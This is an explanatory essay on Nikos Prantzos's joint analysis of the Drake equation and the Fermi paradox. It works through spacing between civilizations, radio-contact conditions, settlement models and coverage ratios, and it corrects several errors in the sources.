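# Prantzos's joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox

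## Reducing the Drake equation to three factors

The Drake equation is a formula for the number of technological civilizations in the Milky Way, meaning societies able to send radio signals or travel between stars. The astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 for the first scientific meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, at Green Bank, West Virginia. The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the conflict between the expectation that such civilizations are common and the lack of any sign that one has come here.

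Nikos Prantzos, an astrophysicist at the Institut d'Astrophysique de Paris, put the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox on one diagram. In *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013), he reduced the equation's seven factors to three, fixed the astronomical one at 0.1 habitable planets a year, and used the other two as axes. Each point on the diagram corresponds to a number of civilizations, and for each point he could work out whether neighbours would have time to exchange radio signals and whether their settlements together would fill the Galaxy. In *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020), he returned to the calculation and listed eight earlier attempts to quantify Fermi's question, none of which, he wrote, explicitly uses Drake's formula.

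That claim is a little too strong. One of the eight is a 1981 paper by William Newman and Carl Sagan, and their earlier report under the same title already joins the two subjects. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, wrote the number of civilizations as N = fL, where L is their mean lifetime and f combines all of Drake's other factors, at about 0.1 a year. They used N to find the distance to the nearest civilization, then used that distance and a slow speed of settlement to find how long a civilization must last to reach Earth, about 30 million years in their main case. Walters, Hoover and Kotra (1981), in *Colonització interstellar*, also reworked the Drake equation to allow for limited settlement. These were exceptions, though. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, complained that most models either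 counted only the civilizations alive now or left colonization out. Prantzos can fairly claim the common diagram, on which radio contact and settlement depend on the same two unknowns, with the speed of expansion as the only addition.

### The seven factors

In its original form the equation is a plain product:

N = R∗ × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

Sagan, who had attended the Green Bank meeting, published an early version of the Drake equation in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963), defining every factor and giving each a value. The table follows his definitions.

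| Factor | Meaning | Value adopted by Sagan |
|---|---|---|
| R∗ | stars formed in the Galaxy per year, averaged over its history | 10 |
| f_p | fraction of stars with planets | 1 |
| n_e | average number of planets per system with conditions favourable to life | 1 |
| f_l | fraction of those planets on which life develops | 1 |
| f_i | fraction of living planets on which intelligence develops | 0.1 |
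| f_t | fraction of planets with intelligent life that produce a technological civilization | 0.1 |
| L | average duration of the civilization, in years | 10 million |

The first six factors multiply to 0.1 a year, so N = 0.1 × L, which gives a million civilizations if L is ten million years. Other guesses give different results. According to Prantzos, A. G. W. Cameron got two million in 1963, while Sebastian von Hoerner in 1962 and Eric Jones in 1981 got fewer than a hundred. Prantzos calls the exercise "rather meaningless" because for most of the equation's history only the present rate of star formation could be measured. Statistics on planets came later, and the fractions for life, intelligence and technology are still unknown. He still uses the equation to lay out what one would need to know.

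Prantzos also corrects a common mistake about L, which has to measure the same phase of a civilization that N counts. If N counts civilizations transmitting by radio, L is the length of the radio phase, which may be much shorter than the civilization's whole life. If N counts space-faring civilizations, L is the length of the space-faring phase.

### Fermi's question and the four assumptions

Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and for decades the story circulated as hearsay. The earliest written record Prantzos found is a footnote in Sagan's 1963 paper, which places the remark at a dinner table during the Second World War. Jones corrected the date in *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report, after writing to the three surviving lunch companions, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. York guessed 1951, but he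 connected the lunch with preparations for a bomb test held that May, which points to the summer of 1950. Konopinski remembered that they had joked about a cartoon, printed in *The New Yorker* on 20 May 1950, of little green men carrying off New York's trash cans.

York also recalled that Fermi went on to estimate the probability of earthlike planets, of life on them, and of humans given life, along with the likely duration of high technology, and concluded that we ought to have been visited long ago and many times over. If so, Fermi used something close to Drake's chain of factors eleven years before Drake did. But Teller remembered little coming of the conversation beyond a remark about the great distances involved, and York was writing 34 years later, when Drake's equation was famous. His account is therefore weak evidence that the question and the equation began as one argument.

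Fermi's question had little effect until 1975, when David Viewing described it as a paradox and Michael Hart independently argued that interstellar migration would fill the Galaxy in a few million years. Hart concluded from the absence of settlers here that there are no extraterrestrials. How the phrase "Fermi paradox" took hold is less clear. According to *The Origin of the 'Fermi Paradox'* (2018), the history of the question is now fairly straightforward, unlike that of the paradox.

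The thought itself is much older. In Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds*, from 1686, a marchioness objects that if the Moon had inhabitants they would already have come to us. Prantzos explains why her objection was weak. Readers of the time believed the universe to be about 6,000 years old, so the Moon's people had had no longer than Europeans to learn to fly, and Europeans had not reached the Moon either. The modern argument needs some civilizations to have had a head start. Prantzos makes this and the other premises explicit:

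- **A.** Ours is not the only technological civilization in the Galaxy.
- **B.** Ours is typical. It is not the first or the most advanced, and others also want to explore and make contact.
- **C.** Travel between stars is feasible for civilizations slightly ahead of ours, and some of them have begun to settle the Galaxy.
- **D.** Settling the Galaxy is quick. It takes less than a few hundred million years, a small part of the Galaxy's age of roughly 10 billion.

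If A and B are true, other civilisations exist, and some of them are older than ours and curious. Under C, they also have ships and a programme of settlement. The Galaxy is so old that their head start can easily exceed the settlement time in D, so the older ones have had time to settle it. Hence "they should be here". Nobody has found them here, so at least one of the four assumptions is false.

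People who think extraterrestrial civilizations exist keep A and give up C or D, or sometimes B. Newman and Sagan, for example, thought Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed of a settlement front, which advances only once a colony has grown rich enough to launch the next expedition. They estimated that the front moves several orders of magnitude more slowly than earlier estimates had it, and suggested that the visitors may only now be about to arrive. Their opponents keep C and D. Wiley, for instance, defends self-replicating probes, machines that build copies of themselves from local material at each star, and cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for them to fill the Galaxy.

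With C and D in place, either A or B has to go, and the choice turns on the Copernican principle, the rule of thumb that our position in the universe is not special. Anyone who applies it to civilizations accepts B and must therefore drop A: we are alone. The other way out is to make us an exception, the first or the most advanced, and then A can survive, though Prantzos exclaims at the price. (His own wording is confusing here. He has the opponents "completely rejecting B" and then uses the Copernican principle, which is the reason for believing B, to dispose of A as well.)

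Prantzos takes B and C as true throughout the calculation and works out the consequences of D. He also assumes A, but he varies the number of civilizations over many powers of ten, and some combinations of values give no second civilization, so A holds in only part of the diagram. None of the four assumptions includes how long a civilization lasts. The Drake equation adds this through L, which matters because an older civilization that died out before it got far poses no puzzle.

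### Production balances loss

Prantzos groups the first three factors as R_ASTRO = R∗ × f_p × n_e, the number of habitable planets formed in the Galaxy per year. The next three become f_BIOTEC = f_l × f_i × f_t, the fraction of habitable planets that ever produce a technological civilization. That leaves

N = R_ASTRO × f_BIOTEC × L

To justify multiplying by L at all, he compares civilizations with radioactive nuclei. A sample of N nuclei with mean lifetime L loses N/L of them each year. Suppose that some process also makes new ones at a steady rate P. Then the number changes as

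dN/dt = P − N/L

While N is small, production exceeds loss and N grows. The loss rate, N/L, rises with N until it equals P. N then stops changing, and in this steady state N = P × L. For civilizations, P is R_ASTRO × f_BIOTEC. If the Galaxy forms 0.1 habitable planets a year and one in a thousand of them produces a civilization, a new civilization appears every 10,000 years on average. If each lasts a million years, a hundred exist at any one time.

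Prantzos believed that nobody had said this explicitly before. Sagan had called his million civilizations a "steady-state number" in 1963, and Newman and Sagan used the same term, but Prantzos wrote out the balance it implies. In a footnote of 2020 he adds that the formula also follows from Little's law, a theorem about queues: the average number of customers in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive times the average length of a visit. Little's law is a better foundation than the analogy with radioactive decay, because an old nucleus is no likelier to decay in the next second than a new one, which is an odd thing to assume about civilizations. Under Little's law, lifetimes can have any distribution, and only their average enters N.

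The steady state requires a production rate that stays roughly constant for much longer than L. In addition, the stars that host civilizations today formed long ago (4.5 billion years ago in our case), when the Galaxy may have been making stars at a different rate. Prantzos answers that the Milky Way is a type of spiral galaxy that evolves quietly, at a nearly constant pace over billions of years, so its average rate can be used. The Drake equation fails for an elliptical galaxy, which made almost all its stars in its first couple of billion years, and he replaces it with an exponential decline. His formula for that case starts from the total number of stars, so it still needs the missing fractions to give the number of civilizations.

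The formula can easily give an N below 1. Prantzos pointed out in 2013 that such a value simply means that the gap between one civilization's appearance and the next is longer than a civilization lasts. N is an average over time, so the existence of our own civilization doesn't rule out values below 1, though many people think it does. In an example Prantzos gave in 2020, each civilization lasts 2 million years and one appears every 10 million years. Over 40 million years, four civilizations exist for a total of 8 million years, so N = 8/40 = 0.2. An outside observer looking at the Galaxy at a random moment would have a 20% chance of finding a civilization there. (This assumes that civilizations never overlap. If they appeared at random moments, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.2), about 18%.) At 0.1 habitable planets a year, one appearance every 10 million years corresponds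 to an f_BIOTEC of one in a million.

A civilization in such a galaxy would be alone for its entire existence, though others had come before it and others would come after. Prantzos thinks our galaxy may be like this. Our existence is not evidence against the idea, because anyone who asks the question necessarily lives in a period when the galaxy has a civilization.

### The value of R_ASTRO

Of the three factors only R_ASTRO rests on observation, and the 2013 estimate has three steps.

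The first factor is the rate of star formation. The Galaxy now turns about 1.9 solar masses of gas into stars each year, which makes about 4 stars at roughly two stars per solar mass. The average rate over the past was probably two to three times higher, so Prantzos adopts 10 stars a year. At that rate, 100 billion stars would form in 10 billion years, which is about the number the Milky Way contains.

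Next he keeps only the 10% of stars with masses between 0.7 and 1.1 times the Sun's. Heavier stars burn out in less than the 4.5 billion years our civilization took to emerge. A planet warm enough for liquid water around a lighter star orbits so close that the star's gravity keeps one side permanently facing it.

The last step is to estimate the share of these stars that have a suitable planet. Prantzos uses a 2011 result from Michel Mayor and colleagues, who found that about 13% of the stars they surveyed have a super-Earth, a planet of 3 to 30 Earth masses. The product is 10 × 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.13, which he rounds to 0.1 habitable planets a year.

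Prantzos calls this an upper limit because the third step treats every star with a super-Earth as though it had an Earth-like planet that stays continuously in the habitable zone. He admits that this is optimistic. The survey counted planets heavier than Earth, and a star can have one of these without having a temperate planet.

By 2020, Danley Hsu and colleagues had analysed data from the Kepler and Gaia space telescopes and found that about 20% of Sun-like stars have a planet of 1 to 1.75 Earth radii with a year of 237 to 500 days. This is much closer than the earlier evidence to the quantity the equation requires. Prantzos also lowered the average rate of star formation to 8 stars a year. The product is now 8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16, which he again writes as about 0.1. He expects any future revision to be by a factor of a few, probably downwards.

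The figure of 0.1 is an optimistic estimate for Sun-like stars only, rather than a strict upper limit. Both products are above 0.1 before rounding, and both exclude red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up the largest class in the Galaxy. Prantzos leaves them out mainly because of their violent flares and the limits on their habitable zones, but he estimates that including them would multiply the number of planets by 10 to 20.

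The uncertainty in R_ASTRO matters less than one might expect, because R_ASTRO and f_BIOTEC enter the formula only as a product. If the true R_ASTRO is ten times higher, a given N corresponds to an f_BIOTEC ten times lower, and nobody knows f_BIOTEC even to within a factor of a thousand. The uncertainty does affect the upper limit on N. Since f_BIOTEC cannot exceed 1, N cannot exceed 0.1 × L, or between 1 and 2 times L if red dwarfs are included. This limit also shows how optimistic the early estimates were. Sagan's 1963 formula was also N = 0.1 × L, but his 0.1 was the rate at which civilizations appear, after allowing for the odds against intelligence and technology. With Prantzos's planet count, the same N requires every habitable planet in the Galaxy to produce a civilization.

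## Testing for radio contact and for a settled Galaxy

Whether two civilizations can meet depends on the distance between them as well as on the number of civilizations, N. Ten civilizations scattered across the Galaxy are much farther apart than ten in one star cluster. Prantzos therefore converted N into a distance between civilizations, calculated the travel time, and compared it with L.

All the steps use the same example. Suppose one habitable planet in a hundred produces a civilization (f_BIOTEC = 0.01), civilizations last a million years on average, and their settlements spread at 1% of the speed of light (v = 0.01c). If 0.1 habitable planets form each year, N = 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The formulas below are Prantzos's, but the example and its arithmetic are ours.

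### Step 1: the distance between neighbours

Prantzos treats the Galaxy as a flat cylinder with a radius R of 12 kiloparsecs (about 39,000 light-years) and a thickness h of 1 kiloparsec (about 3,260 light-years). He spreads the civilizations evenly through it, gives each a sphere of radius r, and sets the total volume of the spheres equal to the volume of the disc:

N × (4/3)πr³ = πR²h

Neighbours sit two radii apart, so the spacing D is

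D = 2r = 2 × (3hR² / 4N)^(1/3)

This works as long as D is smaller than the thickness of the disc. If civilizations are fewer, the spheres stick out above and below it, and only the spacing across the plane matters. N circles then share the area of the disc, N × πr² = πR², which gives

D = 2R / √N

In the worked case, civilizations are about 3,100 light-years apart, just under the thickness of the disc. The spacing would be about 7,800 light-years with a hundred civilizations and nearly 700 with a hundred thousand.

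At a thousand civilizations, where the formulas switch, the thin-disc version gives 2,500 light-years, a fifth less than the other formula. Both also treat stars as evenly spread, though real stars are concentrated towards the centre of the Galaxy. Prantzos estimates that such simplifications change the results by factors of order one, which is small compared with the uncertainty in f_BIOTEC. Claudio Maccone's *The Statistical Fermi Paradox* (2010), which uses a statistical version of the Drake equation, gives an average distance of 2,000 light-years for about 10,000 civilizations, compared with 1,400 from Prantzos's formula.

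### Step 2: time for a question and an answer

A signal and its reply take a time 2D/c, where c is the speed of light. Radio contact therefore requires civilizations to have a lifetime L > 2D/c, or the sender will be gone before the reply arrives. In the worked case, the round trip takes about 6,200 years, so a civilization that lasts a million years could complete about 160 exchanges with its nearest neighbour.

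Putting the spacing formulas into this condition gives a minimum N for each L. With distances in light-years and times in years, c equals 1 and drops out:

N > 48R²h / L³  (D smaller than h)

N > 16R² / L²  (D larger than h)

Prantzos's paper prints the thin-disc condition as N > 16R², without the L². This must be a slip, because the printed condition would require about 25 billion civilizations however long they lasted, and his other results agree with the full formula.

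Prantzos concludes from his diagram that contact is possible only for civilizations that transmit for at least 10,000 years. This is a rounded figure for the best case, in which every habitable planet produces a civilization (f_BIOTEC = 1) and about a thousand exist at once. The two formulas give 6,300 and 7,000 years. The required time rises as civilizations become rarer. By our arithmetic, it is about 29,000 years for an f_BIOTEC of 0.01 and 63,000 years for 0.001, when only six civilizations would share the Galaxy. If fewer than about one habitable planet in 5,000 produces a civilization, the main obstacle is timing rather than distance. Civilizations must then last long enough for two to exist at once, which takes two million years at one planet in 100,000.

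Other calculations give shorter times. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) gives a minimum of about 3,000 years. In its most optimistic case, *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2020) puts neighbouring civilizations 1,030 light-years apart, so a radio signal would take 2,060 years to make the round trip. Including the planets of red dwarfs, which Prantzos leaves out, lowers his own minimum to between 3,300 and 3,900 years. All of these times are far longer than the century or so for which humans have used radio.

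The condition applies only to two-way communication. *The Number of Possible CETIs within Our Galaxy* (2022) distinguishes this from one-way communication, in which one civilization receives another's signal and doesn't reply. Prantzos does not separate them when he concludes that we are unlikely to communicate with, or eavesdrop on, civilizations that transmit for only a few thousand years. But eavesdropping doesn't require a round trip. A civilization that transmits for L years sends out a shell of radio waves L light-years thick, which takes L years to pass Earth even if the senders died long before. By Little's law, the average number of shells passing us at any moment is the rate at which civilizations appear times L, which is N. If every habitable planet produced a civilization that transmitted for 5,000 years, typical neighbours could never exchange messages, but signals from about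 500 civilizations would be passing Earth at any moment. Whether we could detect them would depend on the strength of the signals and on our receivers.

### The silence so far

Nobody has detected such a signal. Spahn and Teufl calculated how likely a detection was in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026). In their model, every habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, and a "Space Age" in which its inhabitants both send and receive signals. Planets can also fall back to an earlier stage. Earth's own Space Age has lasted about 65 years, counting from the first large arrays of radio telescopes. A planet 200 light-years away could therefore have contacted us only if it was in its Space Age at some point between about 265 and 200 years ago.

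Spahn and Teufl ignored everything beyond 500 light-years. They considered this generous, since a civilization like ours could pick up stray transmissions like ours only from less than ten light-years away. They drew the lengths of the stages and the risks of extinction at random, 100,000 times for each assumed share of stars with a habitable planet, from 10% to 60%. For each draw, they calculated an upper bound on the probability of contact, because the exact probability takes too long to compute. To see what follows if Earth is typical, they kept the draws in which a planet takes about 4.5 billion years to reach its Space Age and stays there for between 100 and 10,000 years. The median bound in those draws was 0.034. It was 0.009 if 10% of stars have a habitable planet and 0.054 if 60% do. When planets did not have to resemble Earth, the median bound was 0.213.

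These medians depend on the ranges of the random draws, and there is no evidence for most of the ranges. In one example with fixed values, the bound was 0.27. When Spahn and Teufl cut the risk that an intelligent species dies out, before or during its Space Age, from 10% to 1%, the bound rose to 1. In their model, a planet that loses its technology can regain it, so with low risks of extinction it goes through many Space Ages instead of a few.

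The 500 light-year limit matters just as much. A sphere of that radius takes up one part in 30,000 of Prantzos's disc, so in the worked case of a thousand civilizations it would contain 0.03 on average. If signals are undetectable beyond that range, we should expect silence even if those thousand civilizations each last a million years. Searches have also covered few of the possible frequencies, directions and times. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, judged the failure of these searches to be only very weak evidence against civilizations that communicate by radio. The absence of settlers is harder to explain, because distance would only delay their arrival.

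### Step 3: how a settlement spreads

Prantzos uses the coral model, named after the way corals grow in the sea. Colonists travel only to stars where they have already detected a habitable planet. Once a colony is established, it builds ships and sends them further out, so the home planet doesn't have to supply the whole expansion. The settled region grows as a sphere until it reaches the top and bottom of the Galaxy's disc, then spreads only sideways.

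At 0.1 a year for 10 billion years, the Galaxy has formed about a billion habitable planets. The spacing formula from step 1, with a billion planets in place of N civilizations, puts them 31 light-years apart. The edge of the settled region advances by this distance, d, in the time it takes to fly there and prepare the next launch:

v = d / (flight time + preparation time)

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives the same relation when target stars are evenly spaced and hardly move. Prantzos's ships fly at 0.15c and cover 31 light-years in 206 years. That is about 230 times as fast as the Parker Solar Probe at its closest approach to the Sun, which *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) gives as the human record. The speed of the edge of the settled region depends on how long each colony waits before launching its own ships.

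| Expansion speed | Preparation time (years) | Time for one civilization to fill the Galaxy (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 103 | 400,000 |
| 0.01c | 2,900 | 4 million |
| 0.001c | 31,000 | 40 million |

The last column is the radius of the disc divided by the speed, which assumes a civilization that starts near the centre. One starting from the Sun's position would need about two-thirds longer to reach the far rim. All these times are short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

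If the expansion proceeds at 0.01c, each colony prepares for 2,900 years before launching ships that fly for 206 years, so doubling the ships' speed would speed up the expansion by only about 3%. Prantzos also works out the case in which colonies always launch after 250 years and a slow expansion means slow ships. At 0.01c, each voyage would then last about 2,850 years, and many generations would have to live and die on board unless the travellers were extremely long-lived.

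At 0.1c the settlers reach a few thousand new planets a year towards the end, but the colonies launching the ships are nearly as numerous as their targets, so each has to send only 1.1 or 1.2 ships outward. If some colonies die out, others can send ships back to revive them. Such detours take time. Maccone halves the speed to allow for zigzag routes, as does the textbook by Bennett and Shostak from which the model comes. Prantzos omits this correction, noting that ships twice as fast would make up for it.

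### Step 4: whether the settlements fill the disc

A civilization that expands for its whole lifetime reaches a radius of vL. The test of 2013 is whether N regions of this size, added together, have at least the volume of the disc. For regions smaller than the disc is thick, this means

N × (4/3)π(vL)³ ≥ πR²h

For larger regions, which are flat cylinders, the thickness cancels:

N × (vL)² ≥ R²

If the condition holds, the N civilizations could together have visited the whole Galaxy within the lifetime L of one civilization, and they should have found us. Colonies count as part of the civilization that founded them, so L is the lifetime of the civilization and its colonies as a whole, not of any one settlement.

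In the worked case, vL is 10,000 light-years, three times the thickness of the disc. The combined area of the settled regions is 1,000 × 10,000² / 39,000², or about 65 times that of the disc, so an average place in the Galaxy would be within reach of about 65 civilizations. The test is lenient because it assumes every civilization has already reached the size it will have at the end of its life, and the 2020 version is stricter.

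Prantzos plots L on the horizontal axis and f_BIOTEC on the vertical axis, with a boundary line for each expansion speed. To the left of the line or below it, civilizations are too short-lived or too rare to fill the Galaxy, so their absence from Earth is not puzzling. In his most optimistic example, with an f_BIOTEC of 1 and a speed of 0.1c, a thousand civilizations fill the Galaxy in roughly 20,000 years. He says a single civilization would need a hundred times longer, but his own figure for that case, 400,000 years, is only 20 to 25 times longer.

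On the diagram, the area in which the Galaxy fills up is about as large as the area in which radio contact is possible, even though signals travel ten times as fast as the fastest expansion. Prantzos explains that signals also have further to go. A question and its answer together travel twice the distance between two neighbours, or 4r in the notation of step 1, while each settlement has to grow only to radius r before it meets the next. At 0.1c, an exchange of signals takes 40% as long as settlement, a difference that hardly shows on a scale covering many powers of ten. The gap is wider at lower expansion speeds, and in the worked case the settlements meet after about 155,000 years, 25 times as long as the exchange takes.

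### Step 5: the strong and the weak paradox

Prantzos divides the region beyond the boundary into a strong and a weak Fermi paradox. The paradox is strong where more than 100 civilizations exist and could fill the Galaxy at an expansion speed of 0.01c. It is weak where there are fewer civilizations or where filling the Galaxy takes a higher speed. He calls both cut-offs arbitrary, though the one for speed reflects his view that 0.01c is a much more reasonable requirement than 0.1c. The worked case, with a thousand civilizations and 65-fold coverage, is well inside the strong region.

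Prantzos uses the cut-off of 100 civilizations to deal with explanations based on motive, such as that other civilizations never want to travel, prefer to leave younger civilizations alone, or give up soon after they start. He accepts that any of these may be the answer if only a few civilizations exist. He finds them hardly plausible for a large number of independent civilizations, and assumes that above 100 they can hold for some but not for the majority.

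Hart had argued this way in 1975 against what Wright and colleagues call the "monocultural fallacy", the assumption that a reason that might keep one culture at home applies to every culture of every species for all time. In Hart's example, the inhabitants of a planet of Vega may have had no interest in visiting Earth in 600,000 BC. But cultures change, and their descendants could have become interested one or two thousand years later. Even if they never did, that would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

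In the worked case, the thousand civilizations could fill the disc 65 times over, so 16 of them would be enough to fill it once. Such an explanation must therefore hold for more than 98% of them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes the same point about theories in which all civilizations hide or destroy themselves, and says that a theory that held for 99% of civilizations would do little to resolve the paradox. In the worked case, that would leave ten civilizations, enough to cover up to 65% of the disc.

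This reasoning holds only if the civilizations are independent, so it fails if the same cause affects all of them. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* suggests that technology may level off everywhere at a stage well beyond ours, but without another leap comparable to the harnessing of electricity. If civilizations at that stage cannot build starships capable of carrying settlers, none will settle other star systems, however many civilizations there are. Prantzos rules this out at the start by assuming that interstellar travel is feasible.

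He also argues that old civilizations would want to expand. A civilization more than 10,000 years old that wishes to learn about other life can keep listening for signals, which takes few resources but may produce nothing for tens of thousands of years, or for millions if civilizations are few. It can also travel. After 50,000 years at 0.01c, its settlements would extend 500 light-years in every direction and include some 33,000 habitable planets. Some of these might have life without intelligence, or a society like ancient Egypt's or Greece's, neither of which a radio search would find. Prantzos thinks this would lead most, if not all, civilizations older than a few thousand years to explore seriously, and that the effort of some would make up for others that gave up.

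Other civilizations may not share our desire for knowledge. In discussing the Fermi paradox, *Imagining the Alien* (2026) criticizes us for projecting human experience onto minds supposedly far more evolved than ours. Prantzos calls it "a rather futile exercise" to imagine how civilizations more than a few centuries old might communicate, yet he is fairly confident about what much older ones would want. Even civilizations that want knowledge could explore without settling, by using probes, which Prantzos would have humans send first. The test for a settled Galaxy requires colonies that stay, build ships and launch them again for as long as the civilization lasts.

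His argument about curiosity is also hard to reconcile with his argument about motives. It requires civilizations to be alike enough that nearly all of them want to explore, whereas Hart's reasoning requires enough variety that no single motive keeps them all at home. Hart's reasoning is the safer basis for a strong paradox because it doesn't matter why a civilization expands. In the worked case, only 16 in a thousand must expand, though each of the 16 must continue for a million years.

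## Checking how far the answer depends on lifetime and other assumptions

The 2013 test treats every civilization as though it had finished expanding. Prantzos corrected this in 2020 by simulating civilizations of different ages. He placed between 2 and 1,000 of them at random in a disc the size of the Milky Way, with more towards the centre, where stars are more crowded. Each began to expand at a random time within the last L years, and its settled region grew at speed v until the present.

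The coverage ratio, F, is the summed volume of these regions divided by the volume of the disc. Averaged over its life, a sphere that grows at a steady speed has a quarter of its final volume, and a flat cylinder has a third. With R and h again standing for the radius and thickness of the disc, this gives

F = N(vL)³ / (3hR²)  (vL smaller than h)

F = N(vL)² / (3R²)  (vL larger than h)

By this criterion, the Fermi paradox holds when F is at least 1. In the worked example of a thousand civilizations that last a million years and expand at 0.01c, F is about 22, a third of the 65-fold coverage in the 2013 test.

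### The weight of L

N = R_ASTRO × f_BIOTEC × L, so a longer lifetime means that more civilizations are alive at once. Each has also spread further. F therefore grows as L⁴ for small regions and as L³ for large ones, but only in proportion to f_BIOTEC in both cases. The table shows the worked case with one factor at a time made ten times lower (our arithmetic).

| Case | Civilizations (N) | Final radius of each region (light-years) | F |
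|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 1,000 | 10,000 | 22 |
| f_BIOTEC ten times lower | 100 | 10,000 | 2.2 |
| v ten times lower | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| L ten times lower | 100 | 1,000 | 0.007 |

With a tenth of the civilizations, the Galaxy is still full. With a tenth of the lifetime, less than 1% of it is settled.

Prantzos makes the same point with his simulations at 0.001c. Raising N from 10 to 1,000, with L at ten million years, multiplies the coverage by 100. He writes that raising L from 100,000 years to ten million, with N at 1,000, multiplies it by about 10,000. His own formulas give about 330,000 for the second change, which strengthens his point. The figure is higher because, at the shorter lifetime, the regions are much smaller than the thickness of the disc.

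Prantzos also applies the argument to radio, but it is weaker there. *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) likewise models contact as growing with the cube of the lifetime, L, assuming that a signal can be detected as far away as it can travel in that time. Tsumura (2026), in *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks*, treats detection range and travel distance separately. If transmitters and receivers set a fixed range, the number of civilizations within it grows only in proportion to L. The same would be true of settlers who always stopped at a certain distance from home. L matters more than f_BIOTEC only if civilizations keep expanding for as long as they last.

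### A softer verdict

In 2013 Prantzos called the paradox strong wherever more than 100 civilizations could fill the Galaxy by expanding at 0.01c. In 2020 he argued that the paradox is only weak in a large part of the diagram, and that it "remains to be seen" whether a strong one exists anywhere.

Little of this change comes from the new formulas, since lifetimes about 40% longer would offset the stricter test. The rest comes from his judgement of which values are reasonable. He suspects that expansion faster than 0.01c is beyond any technology. He notes that evolutionary biologists argue that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve, which would make f_BIOTEC small. He also compares L with the lifespans of species on Earth, about a million years for mammals and 11 million for invertebrates, but admits that nobody knows whether these figures apply to technological species elsewhere.

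Prantzos writes that at speeds below 0.01c civilizations must last more than about a million years to cover the Galaxy, "independently of their number". This needs correcting, because in his formulas the required lifetime does depend on their number. At 0.01c, it is 770,000 years if one habitable planet in a thousand produces a civilization, which is close to his figure. But it falls to 360,000 years if one planet in a hundred does, and to 110,000 if every planet does. At 0.001c, even the last case requires 620,000 years. A million years is a fair rule only if expansion is slow or civilizations are rare.

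### Unequal lifetimes

The analysis so far assumes that every civilization has the same lifetime. Prantzos knows that this need not be so, but he thinks the unknown average matters more than the unknown spread around it. He is right about radio contact at a fixed range, because only the average lifetime enters N, but the settled volume also depends on the spread.

Suppose that civilizations appear at a rate of P a year, that a fraction S(t) of them survive to age t, and that a region of age t has volume V(t). The total settled volume is then

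P × ∫ S(t) V(t) dt

If all civilizations last exactly L years, S is 1 up to L and 0 afterwards. For spheres, V grows as t³ and the integral is proportional to L⁴/4. If civilizations instead run the same risk of ending every year, as Prantzos's own comparison with radioactive nuclei implies, S becomes e^(−t/L). The average lifetime is still L and N doesn't change, but L⁴/4 becomes 6L⁴, which is 24 times as large. For flat regions, L³/3 becomes 2L³, which is six times as large.

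In the worked case, F rises from 22 to about 130. In the case with a lifetime of 100,000 years, it rises from 0.007 to 0.11. The increase there is 17 times instead of 24 because the regions of the longest-lived civilizations outgrow the thickness of the disc. The 5% of civilizations that live more than three times the average account for 82% of the settled volume if the regions are spheres and 65% if they are flat.

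Lifetimes could vary far more than this. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) studied how long detectable traces of technology last. In one of their models, the risk that a trace disappears rises for the first thousand years, stays level until 10,000 years, and then falls. Half of the ten million lifetimes they simulated were shorter than about 800 years, but more than 100,000 exceeded a million years.

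A similar case can be worked out for settlement, in which 1% of civilizations last a million years and the rest die out almost at once, so the average lifetime is 10,000 years. With f_BIOTEC at 0.01 and v at 0.01c, the coverage F is 0.22. If every civilization lasted exactly 10,000 years, F would be less than one in a million. The coverage differs by a factor of about 300,000 even though the average lifetime is the same, so Prantzos's remark about the average doesn't hold for a distribution this lopsided.

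Balbi and Ćirković conclude that a trace we can detect has most likely lasted a million years or more, and that a few such traces would be enough for a search to succeed. They warn that a trace can outlive its makers, so its lifetime is not simply a value of L. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, found that the conclusion about long-lived traces fails if long lifetimes are rare enough. They assumed that the frequency of each lifetime falls off as L^(−α), where a larger α means that long lifetimes are rarer. If emissions begin at a steady rate, the chance of detecting one is proportional to how long it lasts. But once α is above about 2, short-lived emissions are so much more common that most detected emissions would still be short-lived. At α = 3, a detected emission has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years.

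Settlement favours long-lived civilizations more heavily than detection does. By the same reasoning, the longest-lived civilizations account for most of the settled volume unless α exceeds 4 for flat regions, or 5 for spheres. Balbi and Grimaldi expect long lives to be rare because a transmitter uses up energy for as long as it runs. That argument may not apply to settlers, because an expanding civilization gains a new star with every colony.

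### Overlapping regions

Prantzos calls F the probability that the solar system lies within somebody's settled region. F can't be a true probability, because it can exceed 1. The reason is that regions placed at random overlap, and F counts the shared volume more than once. The chance that one region misses a given point is 1 minus its share of the disc. Multiplying these chances together for all the regions gives about e^(−F), so the fraction of the Galaxy that somebody has settled is

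1 − e^(−F)

Spahn and Teufl calculate the probability of radio contact the same way, as 1 minus the probability that no planet makes contact.

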